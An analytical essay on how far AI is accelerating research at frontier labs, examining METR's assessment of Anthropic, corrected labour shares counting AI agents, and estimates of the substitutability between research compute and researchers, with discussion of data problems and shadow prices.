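METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered models that Anthropic had not released and gave a higher estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a rate of improvement since October 2025 that is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In its *Review of the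 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

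Anthropic employees gave a much larger number in informal polls, where those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

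The 40/60 lab illustrates the second reason. If σ is 1, 12 times as much cognitive labour raises its research output only 2.7-fold, because the compute for experiments stays the same. A 1.7-fold rise in output, roughly AI's contribution based on METR's figures, would take almost four times the labour. A fairly modest acceleration could therefore come from agents doing a lot of useful work, or from agents doing less work at a lab where labour has a higher output elasticity, so we can't infer how much labour they supply from the pace of progress alone.

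People can also slow the work. At Anthropic, human review of code became the constraint once Claude wrote most of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If coding takes half a researcher's time and agents make it eight times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster.

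### A corrected labour share

A lab that spends 40 on research staff, 50 on experiments and 10 on internal inference will record 40 for staff and 60 for compute in its accounts. If all the internal inference does work that researchers would otherwise have done, cognitive labour and experiments each cost 50. Under the ideal conditions for reading spending shares as elasticities, 1% more cognitive labour from people and agents together would raise output by 0.5%, while 1% more labour from human researchers alone would still raise it by 0.4%.

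The correction is less simple if what the lab pays for its inputs differs from what they are worth. The table shows the result if chips are worth twice what the lab pays for them.

| Treatment of internal inference | Labour | Research compute | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, at cost | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Labour, at cost | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Labour at twice its cost, experiments at cost | 60 | 50 | 55% |
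| Labour, with all chips at twice their cost | 60 | 100 | 38% |

The third row shows an easy mistake to make with OpenAI's figures: valuing the agents at a list price but the experiments at what the lab paid, although both could run on the same chips. If an hour of chip time is worth more because chips are scarce, that applies to experiments too, and the labour share may then fall rather than rise.

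Counting research agents as labour instead of compute would probably have changed Anthropic's spending split only slightly in the first half of 2026. Recorded personnel costs were 34% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute. Suppose internal use of Claude over the half-year was worth $0.9bn at list prices, equal to all staff pay other than shares, and cost 15% of that to provide. Moving that cost from compute to labour would raise the labour share to only 36%. Counting the same use as labour at list price, with other compute still at cost, would raise it to 41%.

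Agent use is growing fast, so the correction could soon be much larger. If the hypothetical lab's internal inference tripled to 30 and nothing else changed, its staff share would fall from 40% to 33%, while its labour share including agents would rise from 50% to 58%.

Internal inference's share of research spending also matters for whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, to raise research effort by at least 15%. One way they estimate this increase is to multiply internal inference's share by an exponent of about 0.15 to 0.3, which measures the effect of better models relative to that of running more copies. If the share is 10%, each point adds at most 3%. Even with the highest exponent, the share would have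 to reach 50% to meet the condition.

Their other method uses Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity and gives about 9% per point, which would imply that internal inference already takes at least 30% of research spending. They think the reported productivity gain is very likely too high, and the exponent comes from older studies of other tasks. The two methods may disagree because either input is wrong.

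### What labs would have to disclose

To calculate a corrected share for a real lab, one would need:

- the cost of internal inference, divided between research agents and other uses such as product engineering, safety monitoring and synthetic data
- the cost of experiments, without final training runs
- the pay of research staff, with shares at their value when granted
- the chip-hours behind each compute figure and the price per chip-hour, so that outsiders can value all chips in the same way
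- results from comparable research tasks done by people, by agents and by both together, to convert agent-hours into researcher-hours

The first four items are accounting figures, and the labs already have some of them. OpenAI must know what share of its research compute goes to internal coding inference, since it published how fast that share grew. Anthropic reported that in one week of July about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety work, compared with 6% for all AI research. To calculate the 12%, it must have had a total for AI-driven research. The fifth is harder because it requires experiments that take researchers' time.

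*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Labs have a reason to withhold some of this information. Anthropic defends its redactions of METR's report by saying the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but a yearly total for internal inference would reveal much less about how a lab gets its results.

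## Estimating substitutability from changes in spending

A single year's labour share is compatible with any value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. Estimating σ therefore requires data on how labs change their mix of the two when relative prices change.

For years nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI labs. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter" and pointed to a study of manufacturing instead. Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices of four AI labs between 2014 and 2024. In one of their two estimates, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, and in the other they are almost perfect complements.

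### The estimating equation

Let H be the number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that people did all the research labour before 2025, so H takes the place of L in the production function. A lab that minimises its costs then chooses its inputs as follows:

1. As before, the cheapest mix is the one at which MPK / MPH = r / w.
2. For the CES function, MPK / MPH = [γ / (1 − γ)] × (K/H)^(−1/σ).
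3. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln[γ / (1 − γ)].

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a straight line.

Multiplying K/H by r/w turns this into a statement about spending:

rK / wH = constant × (w/r)^(σ − 1)

When wages double relative to compute prices, the ratio of compute spending to staff spending changes by a factor of 2^(σ − 1). This factor is about 3.0 if σ is 2.58 and 0.81 if σ is 0.7. A lab that starts with 40% of its research spending on staff would end up spending 18% on staff in the first case and 45% in the second. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses the same link between σ and compute's share of spending to test its assumption that σ is 1.

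The equation holds only if labs can buy as much as they like at a constant price, and if research methods did not shift towards compute for reasons unrelated to prices.

### Data from four labs

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each observation is one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, but these date ranges account for only 25, so the data probably include two that the description leaves out.

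| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (H) | PitchBook's headcounts of all staff | Research staff are a constant fraction of the total |
| Training compute (T) | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by lab and year | A lab with no major release used as much as the year before |
| Research compute (K) | One-third of training compute | The ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 holds for every lab and year |
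| Wage (w) | Accounts of DeepMind for 2014–2023 and OpenAI for 2016–2018; otherwise job adverts, salary websites, visa data and news reports | Salary is 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute (r) | Epoch AI's data on chip rental prices, per arithmetic operation | Each lab used the chips and paid the rates that its likely cloud provider offered |

The regressions include firm fixed effects, which give each lab its own constant. The estimate of σ therefore comes from changes within each lab over time. Lasting differences between labs, such as how well organised DeepMind and DeepSeek are, don't affect it.

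The table gives Whitfill and Wu's main estimates of σ and their robustness tests, with standard errors in brackets. The last column uses their second version of the model, in which labs buy frontier experiments instead of raw compute.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs and years | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
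| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, because it would mean that a lab buys less compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu treat −0.10 as a noisy estimate of zero. In the raw-compute column of the robustness tests, one estimate is below 1, and the one for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out complements, so their description of the tests as qualitatively similar to the main results is too generous for that column.

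The last row addresses a possible confusion of cause and effect. If researchers became better at using compute, labs would pay them more and also give them more chips, even if σ were low. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the change in relative wages that local pay for skilled workers predicts. This probably doesn't help much, because fixed effects remove the lasting differences between London, San Francisco and Hangzhou. Most of the remaining variation comes from changes in each place's skilled pay over the decade, when nearly everything about AI was changing too.

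### Raw compute or frontier experiments

In the frontier version, the compute needed for an experiment grows with the size of the largest models. The number of experiments a lab can run is

E = x × K / T

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. Each experiment costs rT/x. Substituting E for K and rT/x for r in the estimating equation, and collecting terms, gives

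ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

Whitfill and Wu assume that x doesn't change, so it becomes part of the constant. In practice, the frontier version just adds training compute to the regression as a control.

The same spending data can lead to opposite conclusions about substitutability, depending on whether we measure research compute in raw compute or in experiments. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of raw compute halves, and the largest training run becomes eight times as big. Meanwhile, a lab's spending on research compute doubles relative to its spending on staff. If we measure in raw compute, the price halved while relative spending doubled, which implies a σ of 2. But a full-size experiment now costs four times as much, so the same doubling implies a σ of 0.5 if we measure in experiments.

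This is roughly what happened in Whitfill and Wu's data, where research compute per employee rose by about 2.58% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. Training compute is always three times research compute in these data, and headcount was growing, so training compute must have risen by more than that. For each 1% fall in the price of raw compute relative to wages, a full-size experiment therefore became at least 1.6% more expensive relative to wages.

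The truth could lie between the two versions, with the compute needed for a useful experiment growing as models do, but more slowly. On the figures above, experiments became more expensive relative to wages if a tenfold increase in training compute raised the compute needed for a useful experiment by more than about 2.4 times. If the increase was much smaller than that, experiments became cheaper relative to wages, and the rise in compute spending suggests that compute and staff are substitutes. If it was close to 2.4 times, the method fails, because the relative price of an experiment hardly changed.

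So the disagreement depends largely on how well small experiments predict what works at full scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives arguments on both sides. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in ever larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and may get better at it.

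In an earlier draft posted online for comments, Whitfill and Wu said they would pick the frontier version if they had to choose. They argued that adding training compute to a correctly specified raw-compute regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but doing so changed it enormously. They conceded that this reasoning was far from conclusive. In the paper itself, they don't choose between the two versions, and they note that the raw-compute version has better data.

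### Training compute on both sides

The argument for the frontier version is weaker than it looks because of how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute. They had no separate data on it, so they set it to a third of training compute for every lab and year. This has a drastic effect on the frontier regression:

1. Since K = T/3, the variable to be explained is ln(K/H) = ln T − ln H − ln 3.
2. The regression explains it with ln(w/r), ln T and a constant for each lab.
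3. The ln T on the left matches the ln T on the right exactly, so it adds 1 to the coefficient on training compute and nothing to the coefficient on relative wages.
4. Only −ln H is left to determine σ. If b is the coefficient on ln(w/r) when one regresses ln H on the same variables, the estimate of σ is −b.

The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that, at a given level of training compute, a lab with 1% higher relative wages had about 0.1% more employees. It contains no information about how many experiments labs ran, because every lab has the same number of frontier experiments in every year of the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but that isn't reassuring because the same variable appears on both sides of the equation.

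The frontier equation allows another check, which the paper doesn't report. If the model is right, the coefficient on ln T should be 1 − σ, or about 1.10. Given how the data were put together, that would require labs' headcounts to have fallen, on average, as compute became cheaper, but headcounts rose. If they rose by 1% for each 1% increase in relative wages, for example, the coefficient on training compute would imply a σ of about 0.25 instead of −0.10. Both values are well below 1, but both depend on the assumption that the number of experiments never changed.

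Adding training compute would also change the estimate if the raw-compute version were true, because any error in measured training compute enters both sides of the regression. Larger errors push the coefficient on training compute toward 1 and the estimate of σ toward a small or negative number, whatever the true value of σ. One would therefore expect an estimate near zero from very noisy compute data as well as from strong complements.

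Real data on research compute could change the frontier estimate a lot. The estimate of σ would be above 1 if, at a given level of training compute, the ratio of research to training compute rose by more than 1.1% for each 1% rise in relative wages. We don't know whether it did. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 imply that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on other R&D as on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu used a ratio of about a third. If that was right for OpenAI's early years, the ratio had risen about 27-fold by 2024.

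### Missing compute, guessed wages and four labs

The compute figures are also far too low. A reader of the online version calculated that the research compute recorded for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30m. OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1bn on research compute in 2024 alone, so the data omit about 97% or more of that spending.

Whitfill and Wu replied that this need not bias σ. If true research compute is always q times the measured amount, ln q becomes part of the constant and the slope stays the same. Their argument works, but only if q is unrelated to relative wages, which seems unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on models' training compute since 2024 as scarce, so the recorded totals probably miss more in later years, when compute was also cheapest. That would make the raw-compute estimate too low. For instance, if q tripled while relative wages rose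 tenfold, the true σ would be about 0.48 higher than the estimate.

Errors in wages could instead make the estimate too high. At most 13 of the 27 wage figures come from company accounts. The rest are salaries of mid-level researchers, scaled up on the assumption that salary is 40% of total pay. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, all pay other than shares was only about 29% of personnel costs. If shares became a larger part of pay over the decade, true wages rose faster than in the data, and the true σ is lower than 2.58.

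The figures from accounts also have problems. DeepMind's staff costs fell by 39% in 2022, probably in large part because of share awards, and the regression counts such a fall as a wage cut unless headcount also fell. If the wage is calculated as staff costs divided by headcount, errors in headcount pull the estimate of σ towards 1, because a headcount that is 10% too high lowers both compute per employee and the wage by the same percentage.

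The sample also includes only four labs. The standard errors in the table account for how a lab's unusual years tend to come together, but the usual formula for this works well only with many labs. With so few, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the standard error by about 3.2 instead of 2 to get a 95% interval. This puts the raw-compute σ between 1.5 and 3.7, which still points to substitutes.

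Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors by adding random noise to each variable to reflect their uncertainty about it. These are 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for frontier experiments. With the same multiplier, the intervals run from 0.5 to 4.7 and from −1.4 to 1.2. Both include 1, so after allowing for data quality and the number of labs, we can't tell from either version whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

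All of this assumes that σ is constant. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* notes that Epoch AI, Forethought's Tom Davidson, and Whitfill and Wu all framed the question with a CES function, which makes the same assumption. The lower estimate for 2020 onwards might mean that substitution became harder as labs grew, but with only 16 observations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

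### Correcting for better algorithms

Better algorithms let researchers learn more from the same chips, so the price of a chip-hour understates how much cheaper experiments have become. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms. The lab then effectively buys AK units of compute at a price of r/A each, and the estimating equation becomes

ln(AK/H) = σ ln(Aw/r) + constant

Readers of the online version raised this point, and Whitfill and Wu accepted it. Assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months, they got an estimate of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The same numbers appear in the paper's test of a different way to calculate compute prices. Taken at face value, this correction changes the result from strong substitutes to mild complements.

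But the correction seems incomplete, because Whitfill and Wu describe a change only to the price of compute, whereas A belongs in the quantity as well. In the spending equation, a lab's bills for compute and staff are the same whatever happens to A. The data show compute spending rising relative to staff spending while compute got cheaper. If compute got cheaper still once we count better algorithms, the same rise in spending was a weaker response to a bigger fall in price. That lowers the estimate of σ towards 1, but can't take it below 1 if prices and efficiency both follow steady trends.

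We can roughly estimate the full correction from the two published figures. If trends were steady, estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 imply that relative wages doubled about every 15 months and that efficiency (A) accounts for about 65% of the growth in Aw/r. To include A in the quantity as well, we add that share to 0.89, which gives a σ of about 1.5. The corrected figure would stay below 1 only if relative wages had doubled about once a month.

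The raw-compute version therefore still points to substitutes after the correction, though less strongly, and the data problems described above still apply. The correction also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments by the same proportion as for training, which may not hold for every kind of experiment.

In the frontier version, efficiency has no effect. It reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion, so A cancels out of the number of full-size experiments. Chan and colleagues make the same point in discussing whether compute would limit AI progress. A lab could avoid this for a while by not making its largest models any bigger, since each gain in efficiency would then let it run more experiments at that size.

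### Evidence since 2025

No one seems to have replicated the estimate or produced a better one. Cunningham and colleagues surveyed the evidence on this parameter in September 2026, listed only Whitfill and Wu's estimate, and called its findings "inconclusive". Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that survey, so this is also their own later judgment. Chan and colleagues called the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed in the same month. Tadepalli cites the 2025 paper for the possibility that experiments are a strong complement to research labour, but leaves the question to future work.

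*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives more recent figures relevant to the raw-compute version. It estimates that between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's annual compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute's share of combined spending on compute and staff therefore rose unless pay per employee grew by more than 57% a year. Such fast pay growth could be dismissed in most industries, but it can't be ruled out at OpenAI, where share-based pay averaged $1.5m per employee. Whether compute's share rose or fell therefore depends on how one values the shares. The spending figures also cover more than research.

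Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should turn to experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Random allocation would remove the main weakness of the spending data, because a team's budget would no longer depend on its productivity or the year. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to large ones. They acknowledge that testing an idea at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

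Whitfill and Wu (2025) planned randomised trials to measure σ. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such trials among the data they would like labs to produce. Ideally, they would have labs assign random amounts of both labour and experimental compute to teams, but this would be expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment that could help, where experimenters can change an AI research agent's budget and hold everything else fixed. However, a single budget covers data generation, training and evaluation, so estimating σ would also require varying the amount of agent labour separately. The result would apply to agents, which may not substitute for compute in the way people do.

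The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answer for doubling both would show how progress responds to scale, which is needed to interpret the other two answers. But few managers could reliably estimate the effects precisely enough to tell a low σ from a high one. At a lab that spends 40% of its research budget on staff, doubling the number of researchers would raise research output by 25% if σ is 0.5 and by 36% if σ is 2.

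Asking about or testing larger changes would be more informative. If the same lab cut a team's compute to a tenth, the team would keep about 16% of its output with a σ of 0.5 and 35% with a σ of 2. Cutting compute is also cheaper than increasing it, although a trial of a few months might understate how well a team could adapt its methods over years.

Better accounting data would also help. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Several years of these figures would replace the one-third assumption, and the frontier regression would then measure something about experiments. Any series running past 2024 would need the third category, because people no longer do all the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues add that labs would have to publish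 their own price indices, since no existing index suits a budget in which the price of compute falls rapidly and wages do not.

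## Why spending shares may differ from output elasticities

Every estimate of σ from spending data assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of inputs at the prices in the data. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's online draft doubted that Anthropic does this.

The reader guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times as much research from twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times as much from twice as many chips. If σ is 1, these guesses imply output elasticities of about 0.58 for researchers and 0.24 for compute, a ratio of roughly 2.5. Under the ideal conditions, Anthropic would then spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader put the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that. If all of this is right, a dollar spent on researchers adds about nine times as much research as a dollar spent on compute.

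Whitfill and Wu replied that their best data were the 2024 figures for OpenAI's salaries and reported research compute, which give a ratio of 0.7 and reduce the gap to about 3.6. They accepted the reader's broader point that the cost of an input may not be proportional to the amount a lab buys, which could bias their estimate of σ.

The elasticities in this comparison are one person's guesses, and nobody has measured them. If doubling compute had the same effect as doubling staff, the gap with OpenAI's figures would be only 1.4. The spending ratio is also uncertain. The table keeps the guessed elasticity ratio of 2.5 and varies what counts as spending, using figures from earlier sections.

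| Spending compared | Staff spending divided by compute spending | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the reader's guess | 0.28 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI 2024, salaries and research compute as reported | 0.70 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI 2024, salaries and R&D compute without final runs | 0.16 | 16 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, all personnel costs and R&D compute | 0.52 | 4.8 |
| The same, if researchers received half of personnel costs | 0.26 | 9.6 |

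No value of σ can explain the gap. If research has constant returns to scale and each extra researcher adds less than the one before, doubling the researchers raises output by at most their share of research spending. That limit is 22% for a spending ratio of 0.28 and 41% for a ratio of 0.7, but the reader guessed 50%. So either the guess is too high or labs respond to prices other than those in the accounts.

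### Shadow prices

Suppose one more researcher really costs the lab mL × w, where w is the pay in the accounts, and one more unit of compute really costs mK × r, where r is the recorded price. Economists call these full costs shadow prices. The factors mL and mK are wedges, and a wedge of 1 means that the recorded price is correct. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar of full cost buys the same extra output from either input, so mL × w and mK × r take the places of w and r in the ideal-case result:

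εL / εK = (mL / mK) × (wL / rK)

The spending ratio therefore equals the elasticity ratio only after one multiplies each price by its wedge. The gap in the table is mL / mK.

Suppose compute is rationed, so a lab that wants to produce a given amount of research as cheaply as possible can't get more than a fixed amount of compute. Let κ be the amount the lab would save if it could buy one more unit at the price r. The shadow price of compute is then r + κ, so mK = 1 + κ / r. If the lab can get all the compute it wants, κ is zero.

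Suppose compute is worth twice its contract price to the lab that spends 40 on researchers and 60 on research compute. If pay is the full cost of a researcher, the ratio of the researcher elasticity to the compute elasticity is (40 / 60) × (1 / 2), or one-third. With constant returns, the elasticities are 0.25 for researchers and 0.75 for compute. Using the spending shares as elasticities would give 0.4 and 0.6, which overstates what an extra researcher adds.

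Scarce compute therefore makes the puzzle harder to solve. If mK is 2, closing even the smaller gap of 3.6 requires an mL of about 7. A researcher paid $600,000 a year would then have to cost the lab $4.3m a year in total, or $10.7m to close the gap of nine.

### Costs of hiring beyond pay

Hiring costs push mL above 1. Existing staff have to interview, train and manage recruits, and the accounts record that time as ordinary pay. Labs therefore hire fewer people than they would if pay were the only cost, so the staff share understates researchers' elasticity. The reader suspected that training and management capacity were the main cost of hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both grown very fast since 2021. At Anthropic, where headcount nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, at least 63% of employees had been there for less than a year.

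Ordinary hiring costs still look too small to explain the gap. Suppose a recruit takes up three months of colleagues' time, works at half speed for the first six months and stays for three years. These costs add half a year's pay to three years' pay, so mL is about 1.2. If the colleagues' time is worth five times their pay, mL is still only 1.5.

A limit on how fast a team can grow could produce a much larger wedge. If a lab wants 2,000 more researchers but can absorb only 1,000 this year, spending more on recruitment won't help, and the value of one more trained researcher may be several times the wage. The wedge should shrink as the lab approaches the size it wants.

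Limits on dividing up the work can lower researchers' elasticity without creating a wedge between it and their share of spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by Philip Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, that standard growth models ignore how hard it is to divide, coordinate and recombine research. He is concerned with very large numbers of AI researchers, but human teams have the same problem. If extra people mostly get in each other's way, researchers' elasticity is low and the lab is right to spend little on them. The guess that twice as many researchers produce 1.5 times as much research would then be too high.

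Employers' power over wages also raises mL. Suppose a lab pays 1,000 researchers $600,000 each and must raise everyone's pay by 0.5% to attract 1% more. Ten recruits then cost about $6m in pay plus $3m in raises for existing staff, or $900,000 each, so mL is 1.5. If the lab pays only the newcomers more, mL is still above 1, because the latest recruit costs more than the average pay in the accounts. For this to explain a gap of 3.6, hiring 1% more researchers would have to require raising everyone's pay by about 2.6%. That seems high for a lab that could nearly triple its headcount in a year.

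### Scarce compute

There is strong evidence that labs can't get all the compute they want. Amazon's chief executive said that large blocks of committed capacity at its cloud business were largely sold out through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on its draft prospectus.

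Lack of money doesn't seem to be the reason. Anthropic had raised $141.1bn by the end of June 2026 and held $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments, according to filing figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It can also borrow through its suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50bn of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9bn, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

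The size of mK is unclear. Anthropic buys expensive short-term compute, so extra compute must be worth at least that price to the company. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* reports that in China, the rent for H200 chips available within about 20 days was 14% above an earlier quote for a five-year contract, though the outlet warns that the two prices are not directly comparable.

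Changes in rental prices suggest much larger wedges for labs with older contracts. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the rise in rents during 2026 at 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. A lab that fixed its price in January would therefore have an mK of 2.6 on its H200s and 1.35 on its H100s. The wedge of 2 in the worked example is within this range.

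Another way to value compute is by the revenue it could earn from serving customers. Based on costs listed by Tom's Hardware, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $5.50 of revenue, after deducting partner fees and marketing. If the company could have served more customers on the same terms, each dollar of compute it used for research cost it about $5.50 in lost revenue. The true cost is probably well below that, because the customers it turns away are likely to be worth less than average and it can rent some extra compute.

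SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has a more direct measure of what its chips are worth. In its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company says Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25bn a month for computing capacity. When SpaceX's own researchers use such chips, the company gives up rent that its research costs don't include.

### Contracts, discounts and market power

A lab with long contracts can have the opposite problem of having to pay for compute it doesn't use. CNA reports that about 80% of the $518bn of commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If the company spends less with Amazon than the $110bn it has promised by 2036, it must pay the difference. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company's total commitments had reached $900.9bn by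 10 November, with much of the spending extending to 2045.

If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could be left paying for chips it has little use for. Using one more of them for research would cost almost nothing beyond electricity, so mK could be far below 1. The accounts would still show large compute costs, so compute's share of spending would overstate its elasticity. This could explain a gap like the reader's, but it doesn't fit a year in which Anthropic had to rent $5bn of extra compute at short notice.

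Some suppliers are also investors, so contract prices may include more than compute. Amazon, for example, made an early $4bn investment in Anthropic. Mint's *Explained* puts Amazon's total investment since 2023 at $13bn and describes a further $15bn of financing that Amazon will release as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. If buying $20bn of compute also gives a lab access to loans worth $1bn more to it than ordinary loans, the compute effectively costs $19bn, and mK is 0.95.

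Bulk discounts have the same kind of effect, but it could be larger. If a lab pays $3 an hour for each of its first 100,000 chips and $2 for each of the next 50,000, its average price is $2.67 but one more chip costs only $2, so mK is 0.75. Whitfill and Wu said that data on how Nvidia discounts bulk orders would help them account for this.

Nvidia's pricing power does not by itself make a lab's spending ratio differ from its elasticity ratio. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the market for AI chips is not competitive, because Nvidia has such a large share of it. But if Nvidia charges several times what a chip costs to make and sells labs as many as they want at that price, each lab still buys chips until the last one is worth what it pays. The lab uses less compute than it would at a lower price, but the two ratios remain equal. A wedge between them appears if Nvidia rations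 chips instead of raising the price, or if a lab buys so many that it drives up the price of its own later purchases. Either would raise mK.

### Effects outside current research

Labs may buy compute for reasons other than this year's research, such as serving future customers or stockpiling it for when AI can do more of the research. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and having it available for future customers is worth $0.50 an hour to the lab. Until those customers arrive, the lab will use the chip for research worth as little as $1.50 an hour, so mK is 0.75 ($1.50/$2). When customers are already waiting, the value of serving them raises mK instead, and this effect is probably larger.

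Unlike chips, researchers can take what they know to a rival. If a researcher has a 10% chance of leaving for a competitor each year, and losing their knowledge would cost the lab $3m, that risk adds $300,000 a year to the cost of employing them. If their pay is $600,000, the full cost is 1.5 times their pay (mL = 1.5). The lab therefore employs fewer researchers than would be best for its research output alone.

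Secrecy has a similar effect even if nobody leaves. Each additional person who knows about an unreleased method could reveal it, so a lab may keep a team small even when more people would speed up the work. Compute carries such risks too. CNA notes that Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for infrastructure while all three develop competing models. But a lab can rent more chips from a supplier it already uses without telling anyone new how its research works.

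Because researchers differ in talent, it is hard to define what doubling their number means. If the next recruits are half as good as the present staff but cost as much, 1% more staff adds only half as much research. The elasticity ratio then falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the gap with OpenAI's spending ratio falls from 3.6 to 1.8. If those recruits also cost half as much, a dollar still buys the same amount of talent and the gap remains. A few top researchers may be worth many times their pay, and a lab can't simply hire more like them, so mL could be very large for them.

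### Constant wedges and estimates of σ

Wedges do less damage to estimates of σ than to estimates of elasticities. With them, the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate becomes

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(mL/mK) + constant

If the wedge ratio mL/mK is constant over time, the lab's constant in the regression absorbs it, just as it absorbs a constant undercount of compute. Even a ninefold gap then doesn't affect the estimate of σ, but it still distorts elasticities read from this year's spending shares.

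This defence fails if the wedge ratio changes along with relative prices. Suppose wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, and hiring became hard enough to triple mL/mK. Labs would have moved towards compute partly because hiring was harder, but the regression would attribute the whole move to prices. An estimate of 2.58 would then correspond to a true σ of about 1.7. If compute had become scarcer instead, and mL/mK had fallen to a third of its earlier value, the true σ would be about 4.9.

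The reader thought the wedges had probably changed, because the AI industry is so different from a decade ago. Whitfill and Wu agreed that the costs of rapid hiring might have mattered only from 2021 to 2024. They suggested adding earlier headcounts to the regression as a control, which could partly correct for this.

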